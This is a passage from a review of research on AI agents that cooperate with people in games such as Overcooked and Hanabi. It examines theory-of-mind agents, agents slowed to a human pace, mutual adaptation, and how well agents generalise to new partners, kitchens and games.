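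More importantly, nobody has shown that training an agent on these reports makes it work better with people. Chen and colleagues present action prediction as a diagnostic rather than the final aim. In Hanabi, a clone that predicted people's moves well was still a very poor partner, and predicting people's explanations could be just as inadequate. A direct test would train two otherwise identical agents, one on players' actions alone and one on their actions and reports, and compare how well each works with new people.

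## Should an AI partner be built around how people think?

Designers can bring human thinking into an AI partner by asking players for their thoughts or by building in a theory of how people think, which may require no human data. Both are forms of *cognitively grounded alignment*, which uses data or theories about how people think to make an AI partner's picture of the task and of its partner fit the human's.

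The idea that an AI partner should be built around how people think covers three separate claims about what a good partner does. Suppose Ana is cooking with an AI in Overcooked-AI. The first claim is that the agent should infer what Ana wants, believes and intends. If she is walking towards the dishes, it should conclude that she means to serve the soup and leave that job to her. The second is that the agent should be legible, meaning that it acts in ways Ana can interpret. For instance, it could head straight for the onions so that she can see which job it has taken. The third is that there should be mutual adaptation, with the agent continuing to adjust to Ana as she adjusts to it. If she starts leaving onions on the central counter, it should start collecting them there, which gives her a reason to leave more.

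An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A traffic light is easy to read but infers nothing about drivers, and a good detective may understand a suspect thoroughly without revealing what they think.

### Understanding a partner is not the same as having good values

An AI partner can understand people without wishing them well. Fraudsters, for example, succeed because they can work out what their victims believe. Giving an AI good values means making it pursue the right goals, which none of the three claims is about.

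Agents can also share a goal completely and still fail as a team. In a demonstration from a hunting game, three AI hunters received the same reward for catching any of four prey, but each chased a different one and they caught nothing. *Imagined We* (Zhao, 2023), a thesis on human cooperation and reinforcement learning, argues more generally that giving every agent the same reward determines in advance that they will cooperate, but not how they will do it.

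*Alignment Games* (2026) uses "alignment" in this narrower sense. It describes conceptual alignment as something collaborators do during a task until they understand each other well enough for that task, even if they disagree about everything else. Overcooked and Hanabi can test this kind of alignment but not an agent's values, because the score gives every player the same goal.

### The argument and its premises

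The case for grounding a partner in human thinking runs roughly as follows:

1. Teamwork requires each partner to predict the other.
2. People predict others by attributing goals and beliefs to them.
3. An agent that does the same, and whose behaviour people can read in the same way, is therefore easier to work with.
4. Records of actions alone do not reveal goals and beliefs, so designers also need people's reports or a theory of how people think.

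The first premise has wide support. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* states that successful joint action relies on predicting what the others will do. But such predictions need not refer to anyone's mind. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui and colleagues questioned whether hunting together requires advanced cognition. Their simulated predators could only learn to associate events with rewards. According to eLife's *What does it take to hunt together?*, the predators still learned to work together when prey was hard to catch alone and the hunters shared the food.

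Those predators learned alongside one another, so each could pick up the others' habits, but someone who meets an AI partner for the first time has no such history. The premise also matters less when there is time to react. In Forced Coordination, a cook can wait for an onion to appear on the counter and then pick it up, losing a few seconds.

The second premise describes something people clearly do. *Trust and Cooperation* explains that if you know any two of a person's situation, goals and actions, you learn something about the third. If Ana wants to serve soup and the soup is ready, you can expect her to fetch a dish. If she fetches an onion instead, she may not have noticed that the soup is ready. *What's Yours Is Mine* holds that people spontaneously represent a co-actor's goals.

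However, people don't always predict this way. You can expect the car in front to stop at a red light without considering what its driver believes. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) argue that cooperation varies hugely, and that rich cognitive abilities may explain much of human cooperation but not all cooperation.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion in step 3 doesn't necessarily follow. People may predict each other by reasoning about goals and beliefs, but an AI could predict them just as well in another way. Only experiments can show whether an agent that reasons about minds makes a better partner.

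### Committing to one prey

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, built an agent on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory of what makes human cooperation distinctive. Gilbert holds that people acting together commit to a goal "as a body", so no member may simply drop it. Developmental studies fit this theory. Zhao describes experiments in which children who had already received their own reward kept working until their partner had one too, and others in which 18-month-olds tried to bring back a partner who had wandered off.

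In the experiment, three hunters chased one, two or four stags around a screen. The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters had to work together to corner them. The whole team earned a point whenever anyone touched a stag. When there were several stags, the hunters also had to settle on one without talking.

Each agent imagines a single mind, "We", that controls all three hunters, and tries to work out which stag it is after. At every time step the agent goes through three stages:

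1. It picks a stag at random, according to its current probabilities for what "We" is chasing.
2. It works out how all three hunters should move to catch that stag, and carries out its own part.
3. It watches how all three hunters really moved, and updates its probabilities.

The update uses Bayes' rule. If g is a possible target, s the positions on the screen and a the moves of all three hunters, then

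P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | g, s) · P(g)

Suppose a hunter starts out thinking the team is equally likely to be chasing stag A or stag B, and then sees moves that are three times as likely if "We" is chasing A than if it is chasing B. The probability of A rises to 75 per cent, and a second set of moves with equally strong evidence raises it to 90. Every hunter watches the same moves and acts on what it concludes, so their guesses tend to converge.

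Tang and colleagues compared the Imagined We hunters with hunters trained by a standard form of reinforcement learning in which all of them receive the same reward. With one stag, the two kinds of hunter were identical. For two and four stags, the reward-sharing hunters were trained further, while the Imagined We hunters reused the policy for one stag and used inference to choose a target.

Thirty-three students played the same game in 11 groups of three. They scored more with four stags than with one or two. The Imagined We teams' scores did not change significantly (p = 0.331), and the reward-sharing teams' scores fell with each increase in the number of stags. Long touches, which suggest that the hunters had cornered a stag rather than brushed against it, made up the largest share of touches for people, followed by Imagined We and then reward sharing.

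The paper's measure of how consistently hunters chose their targets is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues conclude that the reward-sharing hunters were less consistent. The figures support this for two stags, but with four, the written results show those hunters' choices as the most concentrated, so either the conclusion or the reported direction of the difference is probably a mistake.

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers replaced one person in a recorded game with an agent and left the other hunters' movements unchanged. An Imagined We agent matched the original team's choice of stags much better than a reward-sharing agent did. The experiment did not test live cooperation, though, because the people in the recording couldn't respond to the agent.

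A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), tested the agents in live games with people. Imagined We hunters cooperated with their human partners, but reward-sharing hunters did not. According to the paper's project page, teams that mixed people with Imagined We agents performed about as well as all-human teams, and people found the experience similar. Adding reward-sharing hunters made both worse.

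Two of the published demonstrations show how this can happen. In one, an Imagined We hunter chases the same prey as one person, then switches away just as the second person joins the chase. After some confusion, it returns to the prey that both people are pursuing. In the other, two people start chasing the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter keeps chasing a different one. One person eventually gives up on the shared target, and all three end up chasing different prey. The agent's failure to join the two people seems to have broken up their partnership, even though they had been coordinating well.

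This is good evidence that sharing a reward is not enough, but weaker evidence that an agent needs a theory of human commitment, because the comparison agent's training did nothing to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play, or as a best response to a model that imitates human hunters, would have been a harder test. A simple rule such as "chase whatever the other two are chasing" might also have done well.

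The Imagined We agents are more rigid than people because they always treat the three hunters as one group chasing one stag. Tang and colleagues suggest that people scored more with four stags because they sometimes left two hunters to hold one stag while the third went elsewhere. The agents' advantage is that they used a theory of how people cooperate instead of human games in training.

### Choosing a strategy to suit the partner

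*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that one agent trained with many simulated partners will settle on a single way of playing that is acceptable with all of them but ideal with none. Its system learns several specialised policies and chooses between them during the game.

They first train a varied pool of partners, ten in the main experiment, and group those that play alike. The similarity between A and B is their combined score when they swap partners, divided by their combined score with their own partners:

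s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

If both earn 200 points with their own partners and 150 after swapping, their similarity is 0.75. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pool into groups, and the researchers train one best response for each group.

The system chooses between the best responses by comparing predictions of what the partner intends to do next, such as "pick up an onion from the pile" or "put an onion in the pot". One neural network learns to predict the intentions of partners in general, and each group has a network trained only on its own members. As the new partner plays, the system uses the best response for the group whose predictions stay closest to the general network's. It starts each game with a random choice because it hasn't yet seen the partner do anything.

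Ni and colleagues tested the system in seven Overcooked-AI kitchens with ten partners it had not played with before. It did at least as well as a single best response in six of the kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. When Ni and colleagues varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, larger pools helped both methods, but helped the adaptive system more.

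Explicitly describing intentions helped only a little. When the researchers replaced their 44 intention labels with the game's six basic actions, the average score fell only slightly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising which type of partner is playing and switching strategy, which doesn't require attributing anything like a belief to that partner.

No people took part. The unfamiliar partners were trained with the same method as the familiar ones, but with different random rewards, so they may have been much easier to recognise than a person would be.

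### Two tests with people

Language models can describe a partner's mind in words. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines two language models in a more complicated version of Overcooked. A large, slow model infers what the person knows about the game, then their style of play, then what they are trying to do. A smaller, faster model uses these conclusions to choose actions such as "chop tomato".

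In the first experiment, a person played with a fixed strategy, five times in each kitchen. These are the average scores:

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| HLAgent, an earlier language-model agent | 99 | 60 | 87 |
| System without the theory-of-mind module | 44 | 23 | 9 |

In the second experiment, 30 people played however they liked, and the full system again scored highest in all three kitchens. The players rated it just over 4 out of 5, compared with about 3 for HLAgent and just over 2 for the version without the module.

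Removing the theory-of-mind module probably removed more than theory of mind, so the drop in the last row is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The large model did its reasoning inside the module, and without it the small model had to manage the kitchen on its own. This would explain why the version without the module did so much worse than HLAgent. The full system's lead over HLAgent is a fairer measure of what theory of mind adds, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

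*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied theory of mind more directly. Sixty-eight people made burgers in an Overcooked-style kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, and each played both with and without the agent's theory-of-mind ability. The ability did not significantly change the team's performance, but it helped people understand the agent and feel understood by it.

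Participants judged the agent more by its actions than by its messages. Teams that could send messages in both directions performed worse than the others, and most participants found messaging an extra burden. In a fast game, an agent may communicate better by picking up the right ingredient than by saying that it will.

Neither experiment tested an agent trained on human games or with a large group of simulated partners, so they can't show whether reasoning about minds works better than those methods. But in Hanabi, people's plays failed less often with the intent-reasoning agents, which suggests that the benefit depends on how much a game relies on reading intentions.

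### Acting at a human pace

An agent's legibility depends on when it acts as well as what it does. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested this in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* by changing the timing of an Overcooked agent trained through self-play, but not its policy. In one study, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In another, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from games between people.

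After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one, for 20 rounds each. The researchers compared these teams with 62 human pairs and with pairs of AI agents, using the ratio

complementarity = team score / higher of the human-pair and AI-pair scores

A ratio above 1 would mean that a person and an AI together did better than either two people or two AIs. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one.

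The teams did not outperform either benchmark at either speed. Even with the slowed agent, they delivered fewer soups than human pairs (p = 0.04) and AI pairs (p = 0.03). Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the pace did not improve overall team performance. The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 may make the change look larger than it was, because slowing the agent also slowed the AI pairs and so lowered the score the teams had to match.

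The division of labour did improve with the slowed agent. People did more of every kind of work than the fast agent did. The slowed agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and serving. Work was also more evenly balanced (p < 0.001). But the two agents were tested in separate studies, so differences between the participants may have contributed.

Human timing may have helped for a reason unrelated to legibility. The agent had practised only with a copy that acted as often as it did, so a slower human partner put it in unfamiliar situations. Slowing the agent down made the partnership more like its training. Roessling and colleagues propose training agents with partners that act at many speeds, which would help separate the two explanations. If such an agent worked well with people at full speed, human timing would matter less.

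### Should both sides adapt?

The usual approach to alignment treats the person as fixed and adjusts the AI. Li and Song argue in *Co-Alignment* (2025) that this wastes what people could learn from AI. They compare good collaboration to a chess grandmaster and an engine, who play best together when each learns from the other's strengths, not when the grandmaster copies the engine's moves.

Their system trains two policies together, one for the AI and one for the human side. A simplified version of what it minimises is

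L_task + λ_A · max(0, KL_A − τ_A) + λ_H · max(0, KL_H − τ_H)

The first term rewards success at the task. KL_A and KL_H measure how far each side has moved from its starting policy, and each side is penalized only for moving beyond its limit, τ_A or τ_H. The full version also encourages simple messages and compatible internal representations, and penalizes help from a third network that acts as an instructor.

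In the main test, the AI moves through a grid of 64 squares but sees only the nine around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages such as "N" or "3". The pair reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of games with the full system and 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted.

No people took part in the experiments. The "human" was a neural network that had a 10 per cent chance of updating its habits after a message or instruction and occasionally garbled its own messages. Li and Song acknowledge this and call for tests with people. They showed that two programs can do better when both can learn, which is much less surprising than the same finding about a person and an AI would be.

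The comparison also changed several things at once. The version in which only the AI adapted had no learned messages, no instructor and no help with matching representations, so any of these could account for the difference. In separate tests of variations on the system, the best variant reached the goal only 15.6 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 85.5 per cent for the full system.

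The penalty can limit how far a simulated person drifts because the designers control that person's policy, but with a real partner they would control only the AI. Li and Song recognise that a system that shapes its users' behaviour raises ethical questions, and that technical limits don't determine how much influence is acceptable.

People adapt to AI partners whether or not the AI was designed for it, as they did to the self-play agent in Cramped Room. The question for mutual adaptation is whether an agent that adapts in return does better than a predictable one that leaves the adjusting to the person. An agent that keeps changing may be harder for the person to learn. For example, the Imagined We hunter switched targets just as a person joined it, so both partners adapted but ended up chasing different targets.

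### What can designers learn from actions alone?

The fourth step of the argument is that action records don't reveal goals and beliefs. These experiments suggest that this claim is too strong. The Imagined We agents inferred a target from movement alone, and Ni and colleagues' system could tell types of partner apart using only basic actions. Roessling and colleagues took human timing directly from game logs.

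Inferring a person's goal from their actions works when there are only a few possible goals and each leads to different behaviour. If someone is running after one of four stags, it soon becomes clear which one. Inference works less well for an ambiguous action, such as putting an onion down on the counter. The cook's next move often makes the reason clear, since someone who wanted a free hand will probably fetch a dish, but by then a partner may already have taken the onion.

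Theory can supply some of the missing information without players' reports. Imagined We assumes that hunters are committed to one target, so a few seconds of movement can indicate which one. But this assumption can be false, as it was when people split up to hunt. Players' reports could expose such mistakes, though the reports in ALMANAC improved predictions only modestly.

### The case for partners that don't think like people

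Some of the best partners contain no explicit model of human thinking. In Hanabi, a best response to a clone was a good partner for the human proxies even though it predicted people's moves badly. In Overcooked V2, the policies that coding agents wrote could settle on a signal by learning how a partner responded to it, without modeling the partner's reasons.

Defenders of the cognitive approach can plausibly reply that these agents already contain some human thinking. A clone of human play reflects people's goals without representing them, and a language model is trained on many descriptions of what people want and believe. But this reply weakens the case for adding a separate theory of mind. If ordinary training supplies enough knowledge of people, an explicit model must improve the results to be worth adding.

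A second objection is that people may be able to adapt to the AI instead. People learn to work with guide dogs, foreign colleagues and unfamiliar machines, and an AI that plays strangely but consistently may only require some practice. But people who dislike a partner may stop playing before they learn its habits. In Hanabi, people disliked an agent whose hints they couldn't interpret, even after scoring highly with it.

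The most important objection is that an AI that thinks like a person may have less to offer a human partner. Suppose a person and an AI each miss 10 per cent of the faults in a machine. If their errors are independent, together they will miss only 1 per cent. If they miss the same faults because they think alike, the second inspection adds nothing.

People can also learn from an AI's unusual ideas. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* followed groups of players over several generations. In some groups, the first generation could learn directly from machine players. These groups earned significantly more than human-only groups in that generation, and still did in the fourth (p = 0.010), which had only a distant link to the machines. The players gained by learning the machines' strategies rather than by working alongside them, but the gain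 depended on the machines having found something that people hadn't.

This counts against making an AI reason as people do, and none of the three claims about inference, legibility and adaptation requires it to. An agent can find a solution by a method no person would use and still present its part in a familiar way. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agent searched through far more possibilities than a person could, but a penalty for departing from human play discouraged it from giving hints that people wouldn't normally give.

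Making an AI partner's actions easy to understand still lowers its performance when the best action is one that people don't expect. Pairs of Roessling and colleagues' AI cooks easily outscored human pairs at full speed, but not at human speed. Giving up performance makes sense only if the person contributes enough to make up for the loss. If two AI agents could run the kitchen by themselves, a designer who cared only about soup deliveries would have little reason to slow them down.

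## How well do these agents carry over to new people, tasks and games?

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far in the same kitchen or card game used for training, and changed only the partner. An AI teammate in a home or an office would also encounter rooms, tasks and rules that its developers never saw. Many studies pair agents with new people in a familiar layout, a few do so in a new layout, and fewer still test an agent in a game it did not train on. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training an agent to cooperate in games helps it cooperate on everyday tasks.

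### New people in a familiar kitchen

Three recent systems try to identify each new partner's style and respond to it, rather than relying on a single style of play that suits nearly everyone. TALENTS assigns the partner to a type and updates that assignment during the game. PIP estimates where an unseen partner is and what they will do next. CooT uses its earlier games with the same partner. All three learned entirely from games between simulated agents but were tested with real people.

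*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, which uses the same kind of neural network as GAMMA to reduce a player's style to a short list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups these styles into types. The researchers then train one agent with generated partners of every type and tell it which type it is playing with, so it can learn a different response to each.

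With a stranger, the agent has to work out the type for itself. It starts by giving each of the K types an equal weight. Whenever the partner acts, it checks how well each type predicted the action and adjusts the weights in two steps:

v_c ∝ w_c · p(a | c)^η

new w_c = (1 − α) · v_c + α / K

Here w_c is the weight on type c, p(a | c) is the probability that type c gave to the partner's action a, and η controls how much each action counts. When η is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule, which the Imagined We hunters used to infer a target. The second step takes a small fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among the types. The agent then plays its response to the type with the most weight.

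The sharing step matters when a partner changes style. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and each of the partner's first 20 actions is four times as likely for type A as for type B. If the partner then switches to actions that are four times as likely for type B, an agent without the sharing step needs 21 of them before it favours type B. An agent that shares out 2 per cent of the weight each time needs only three. Li, Shi and colleagues tested this by swapping one simulated partner for another halfway through a game. The version without sharing kept responding to the first partner's style, and its score fell.

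The algorithm has a mathematical guarantee that limits its errors in predicting actions. The researchers take this to mean that TALENTS will do no worse with a truly new partner than the best response to the most similar type it knows. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many dishes are lost, because an agent can predict actions well and still play badly.

The test with people used a harder version of Overcooked, in which pairs cook two different dishes and orders expire. Each of 119 people recruited online played a four-minute round with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an ordinary best response to simulated partners. The researchers slowed all three agents to a human pace. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the ordinary best response, but not significantly more than GAMMA. The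 researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the published statistics, they analysed the scores of roughly 85 people and the ratings of just over 60.

TALENTS performs less well in kitchens where neither cook can finish a dish alone. In simulated tests of one such kitchen, it averaged 57 points at best, while an ordinary best-response agent trained with the same partners averaged 79. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that when many practice partners are unhelpful, an agent in this kind of kitchen earns too few points to learn from.

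### When the partner is out of sight

TALENTS can always see what its partner is doing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the same cooking game but let each player see only a seven-by-seven square around them, so the partner is often out of view.

This narrow view causes problems in training as well as in play. A model that learns styles from it may confuse two quite different players because it misses much of what they do. Yang and colleagues therefore train one network on both cooks' combined views. They then train a second network, which gets only one cook's view, to describe styles in the same way as the first, and use this second network to generate practice partners.

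Their agent, PIP, also keeps two running estimates. One gives the probability that the partner is in each part of the kitchen, now and up to 20 steps ahead. The other covers what the partner will do in the next few steps and tends to do in the longer run. During training, the simulator provides the partner's true positions and actions to correct these estimates, but during play PIP has only its own view.

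Sixty-six people played for two minutes with each of PIP, GAMMA and GOAT. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GOAT, which searches GAMMA's range of styles for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent, then trains the agent with those partners. Teams averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 people ranked PIP easiest to work with.

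Tests with simulated partners help explain the lead. In the Open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163. Adding only the improved practice partners raised this to 182, adding only the running estimates raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249. The estimates helped most with partners who spent the longest out of view.

PIP's lead over GAMMA was larger when Yang and colleagues let the agents see the entire kitchen, with PIP scoring 256 and GAMMA 143. Guessing where a hidden partner is therefore can't fully explain the lead. Predicting the partner's next actions may matter more, at least in this kitchen, which hides the partner less than the others do.

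### Learning from earlier games

CooT (Coordination Transformer) treats each partner as a new task to learn from examples, much as a chatbot can pick up a format from a few samples in its instructions. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 simulated partners with hidden preferences, such as a dislike of fetching dishes, and a best-response agent for each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict what the best-response agent would do. Its input is the current situation and records of up to five earlier games with the same partner.

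CooT's weights don't change after training. It starts with no record of a new partner, and after each game the latest record is added to its input and the oldest is removed. Including more than five games made it play worse, probably because the older games no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

Wang and colleagues tested four agents with 36 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Each person played eight rounds in a row with each agent:

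| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitator of the best responses | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

People clearly liked CooT, but there is weaker evidence that they liked it because it adapts. Its rating for adaptivity was only slightly above that of MEP, which is trained with varied partners and keeps no record of earlier games. The lead of 10.5 points is also only a little larger than the margin of 9.5 the researchers give for CooT's average. Eight rounds may have been too few to show CooT's full benefit, since it kept improving for about 15 games with simulated partners.

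CooT also adapts slowly to a change of partner, taking one to six games to recover after a sudden switch between simulated partners. An agent would need to respond faster to a person who changes their approach mid-game, and TALENTS is designed to do this.

None of the three studies included an agent trained on human games. Those that compared their systems with GAMMA used a version trained only on simulated play, although training on human games had improved GAMMA in its original study. The results show that identifying a partner's style can help even without human data, but the studies did not test whether a set of styles drawn from real players' games would work better.

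### New kitchens

Agents trained in one kitchen can fail completely in another. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) generated 100 new Overcooked kitchens and used them to test agents from two leading methods, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that often acts at random. Agents from both methods scored zero. Jha and colleagues suggest that such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact" rather than the structure of the task, which is to cook onions and deliver them.

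Their own method, Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), goes back to ordinary self-play but changes the kitchen in every game. The agent π maximises

J(π) = E_m [ J_m(π, π) ]

where J_m is the score in kitchen m and E_m is the average over all the kitchens. A program takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random, and checks that the pair can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The researchers kept the five original arrangements out of training and used them as a test.

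CEC handled new kitchens and, more surprisingly, also worked well with new partners, though it had practised only with a copy of itself. When CEC agents from separate training runs played together in the five original kitchens, they averaged 130.5 points, more than the agents that had trained in those kitchens.

### Why changing the kitchen helps with partners

Jha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a tiny game. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair trained by self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down". Another pair may settle on the reverse, and if a player from one pair then partners with a player from the other, both go to the same square. If the squares and starting positions change every game, "red goes up" no longer works. The players need a rule based on where the squares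 are and where the partner is heading, and separate training runs are more likely to arrive at such a rule. With unfamiliar partners in an arrangement they had never seen, CEC agents earned 0.931 of the maximum reward, close to the 0.955 that a player who responds perfectly would earn.

This works much like the shuffled colours in Other-Play. With CEC, the designer has to write a program that generates enough variety, instead of listing which differences are arbitrary.

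Changing the kitchen during training also reduces distribution shift. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always moved clockwise and another anticlockwise. They struggled together because each pushed the other into places it had rarely visited. CEC agents had moved around much more and could work with both. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar positions cause most failures with new partners in Overcooked.

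Varied kitchens don't remove every arbitrary habit, however. Zhang and colleagues tested CEC in a foraging game where both players must go to the same one of two goals. Moving the goals around doesn't determine which one the players should choose, so agents from separate training runs can still learn different habits. With a new partner and new goal locations, CEC earned about half as much as their own proposed method.

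### Varied kitchens and varied partners

That method, Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains several self-play agents across the generated kitchens and saves each one early, midway and late in training, as Fictitious Co-Play does. A new agent then trains with these saved versions as partners in thousands of kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had already tried varying both partners and kitchens by training E3T across generated kitchens. In the five original kitchens, the resulting agent averaged 28 points in cross-play, compared with CEC's 130.5. The researchers suspected that erratic partners and changing kitchens together made learning too difficult for a network of that size.

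CECP may make this easier by also having the agent predict the kitchen's next state at each step. That state depends partly on the partner's actions, so the agent must anticipate them to predict it well. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this prediction task.

After CECP was trained, the researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the activity inside its network, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. For human partners, the estimates loosely matched their self-reported experience. CECP also adapts to its partner's skill. In one situation, a pot needs one more onion to start cooking, while a nearer pot needs two. CECP tends to use the nearer pot with a skilled partner, who can then fill it, but tends to finish the farther pot with a weak partner, so that at least one soup gets made.

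CECP outscored both Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, although its practice partners were no more varied than theirs. On a scale of how much partners' choices differ, CECP's averaged 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and CoMeDi's 0.43. This suggests that meeting partners in many different kitchens, along with the prediction task, mattered more than having especially diverse partners.

### Tests of new kitchens with people

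Jha and colleagues paired their agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. CEC had trained in neither layout, while Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had trained in both. CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T. People nevertheless rated CEC the most adaptable and least frustrating of the agents, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think CEC yields too readily to people who are playing badly, which makes it pleasant to work with but lowers the score.

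CECP outscored both CEC and the specialised agents in the study with 73 people. It also outscored CEC in 100 more generated kitchens, though its partners in those tests were other agents.

These kitchens are only partly new, because the generator moves the equipment but reuses the walls of the five original kitchens. An agent tested in Counter Circuit has therefore already practised within the same walls. The recipe and the rules also stay the same. The results are good evidence that an agent can cope with a rearranged kitchen and an unfamiliar partner at once, but they don't show how it would do in a kitchen with an unfamiliar floor plan.

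Extra training in a single original kitchen raised CEC's score there but lowered it in the 100 generated kitchens. A developer who tunes an agent for one workplace may therefore have to tune it again whenever the layout changes. Coding agents avoid this by writing a new policy for each kitchen. GPT-6 Astra's policies worked well together in two new kitchens, but those tests did not include people.

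### New games

The CooT and PIP methods have each worked in more than one game, but researchers trained a new agent from scratch for each new game. Wang and colleagues tested CooT in a football simulation, where it scored 2.5 goals per game with unfamiliar teammates, compared with 2.0 for the next-best agent. PIP came first in a mining game, where two players who strike the same gold within three steps earn far more than either can by mining iron alone. The mining test did include a small transfer, since PIP trained on a 16-by-16 map and then played on a 27-by-27 one, with scripted programs as partners.

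Transferring one agent to a game with different rules, controls and graphics is much harder. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built for this purpose. It receives the same screen image as a human player and produces key presses and mouse movements, along with remarks to the user and written reasoning. Users can instruct it with words or images, and it can discuss its plans.

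The team built this agent by further training a small Gemini model on recordings from seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, and three research environments. People produced most of the gameplay data. Each of their recordings combines a written instruction with the screen images, key presses and mouse movements that followed. For the first version of SIMA, DeepMind made some of the recordings with pairs of players, in which one person watched and gave instructions while the other carried them out. The instructions show what the player was trying to do, so the player doesn't have to explain it afterwards.

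The training is essentially behaviour cloning with instructions as an extra input. Human recordings are harder to replace here than in Overcooked, because an open-ended game often has no score for an agent to maximise. The recordings show what an instruction such as "go to the campfire" means in each game. The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model could still converse and reason.

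The SIMA Team tested the agent in two games that were absent from its training, ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks in fighting, gathering and crafting, each from 15 starting points. The team concludes that the agent generalises robustly to unfamiliar worlds. The agent could also learn skills in a new world without further human recordings, by practising tasks that Gemini proposed and scored.

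Minecraft is the more familiar of the two games. There is a lot of writing and pictures about it online, and the SIMA Team chose it partly to see whether the agent could draw on Gemini's existing knowledge. ASKA is a stricter test because it first became available in June 2024, though it shares activities such as gathering, crafting and building with the training games.

These tests show whether an agent can carry out an instruction in a new game, which is a large part of being useful to a person. Unlike the cooking studies, they don't show whether it can divide up work with someone who is acting at the same time and hasn't said what they want. The agent has less to infer when a player can give it instructions in words, but people may not have time to do that in a fast game.

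Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model on Hanabi, and it also got better at a number-guessing game. This is a little evidence that practice in one cooperative game can help in another. But only language models played in either game, so we can't tell from this result whether the gain would hold with human data or human partners.

### Work outside games

No published study appears to have tested whether what agents learn from cooperative games carries over to ordinary joint work. A direct test would have people do a real task, such as preparing a meal or editing a document, with two versions of the same agent, only one of which had learned from cooperative games. In the nearest results, models trained on CoMind's recordings of real kitchens predicted what a helper would do next but did not help anyone, and SIMA 2 explored photorealistic worlds, but another AI model had generated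 them.

An agent that works through a screen, keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, could use office software without new equipment. Some methods that succeed in games would be hard to use for physical work because they depend on things that only a simulator provides. CEC trained for 3 billion steps, which would take about five hours in a simulator running 10 million steps a minute but 95 years on a robot taking one step a second. PIP's training requires the partner's true position at every moment, even when the partner is out of sight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be difficult or expensive to obtain in the real world.

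Products could provide another kind of evidence, because their users choose when to play and when to stop. For example, Krafton developed an AI teammate called PUBG Ally for its online shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds. There seem to be no published results on how it affects a team's performance or whether people keep playing with it. A higher win rate might only reflect the agent's good aim rather than good cooperation. More informative measures would include how often the agent responds correctly to a request and whether players who have tried it choose it again.
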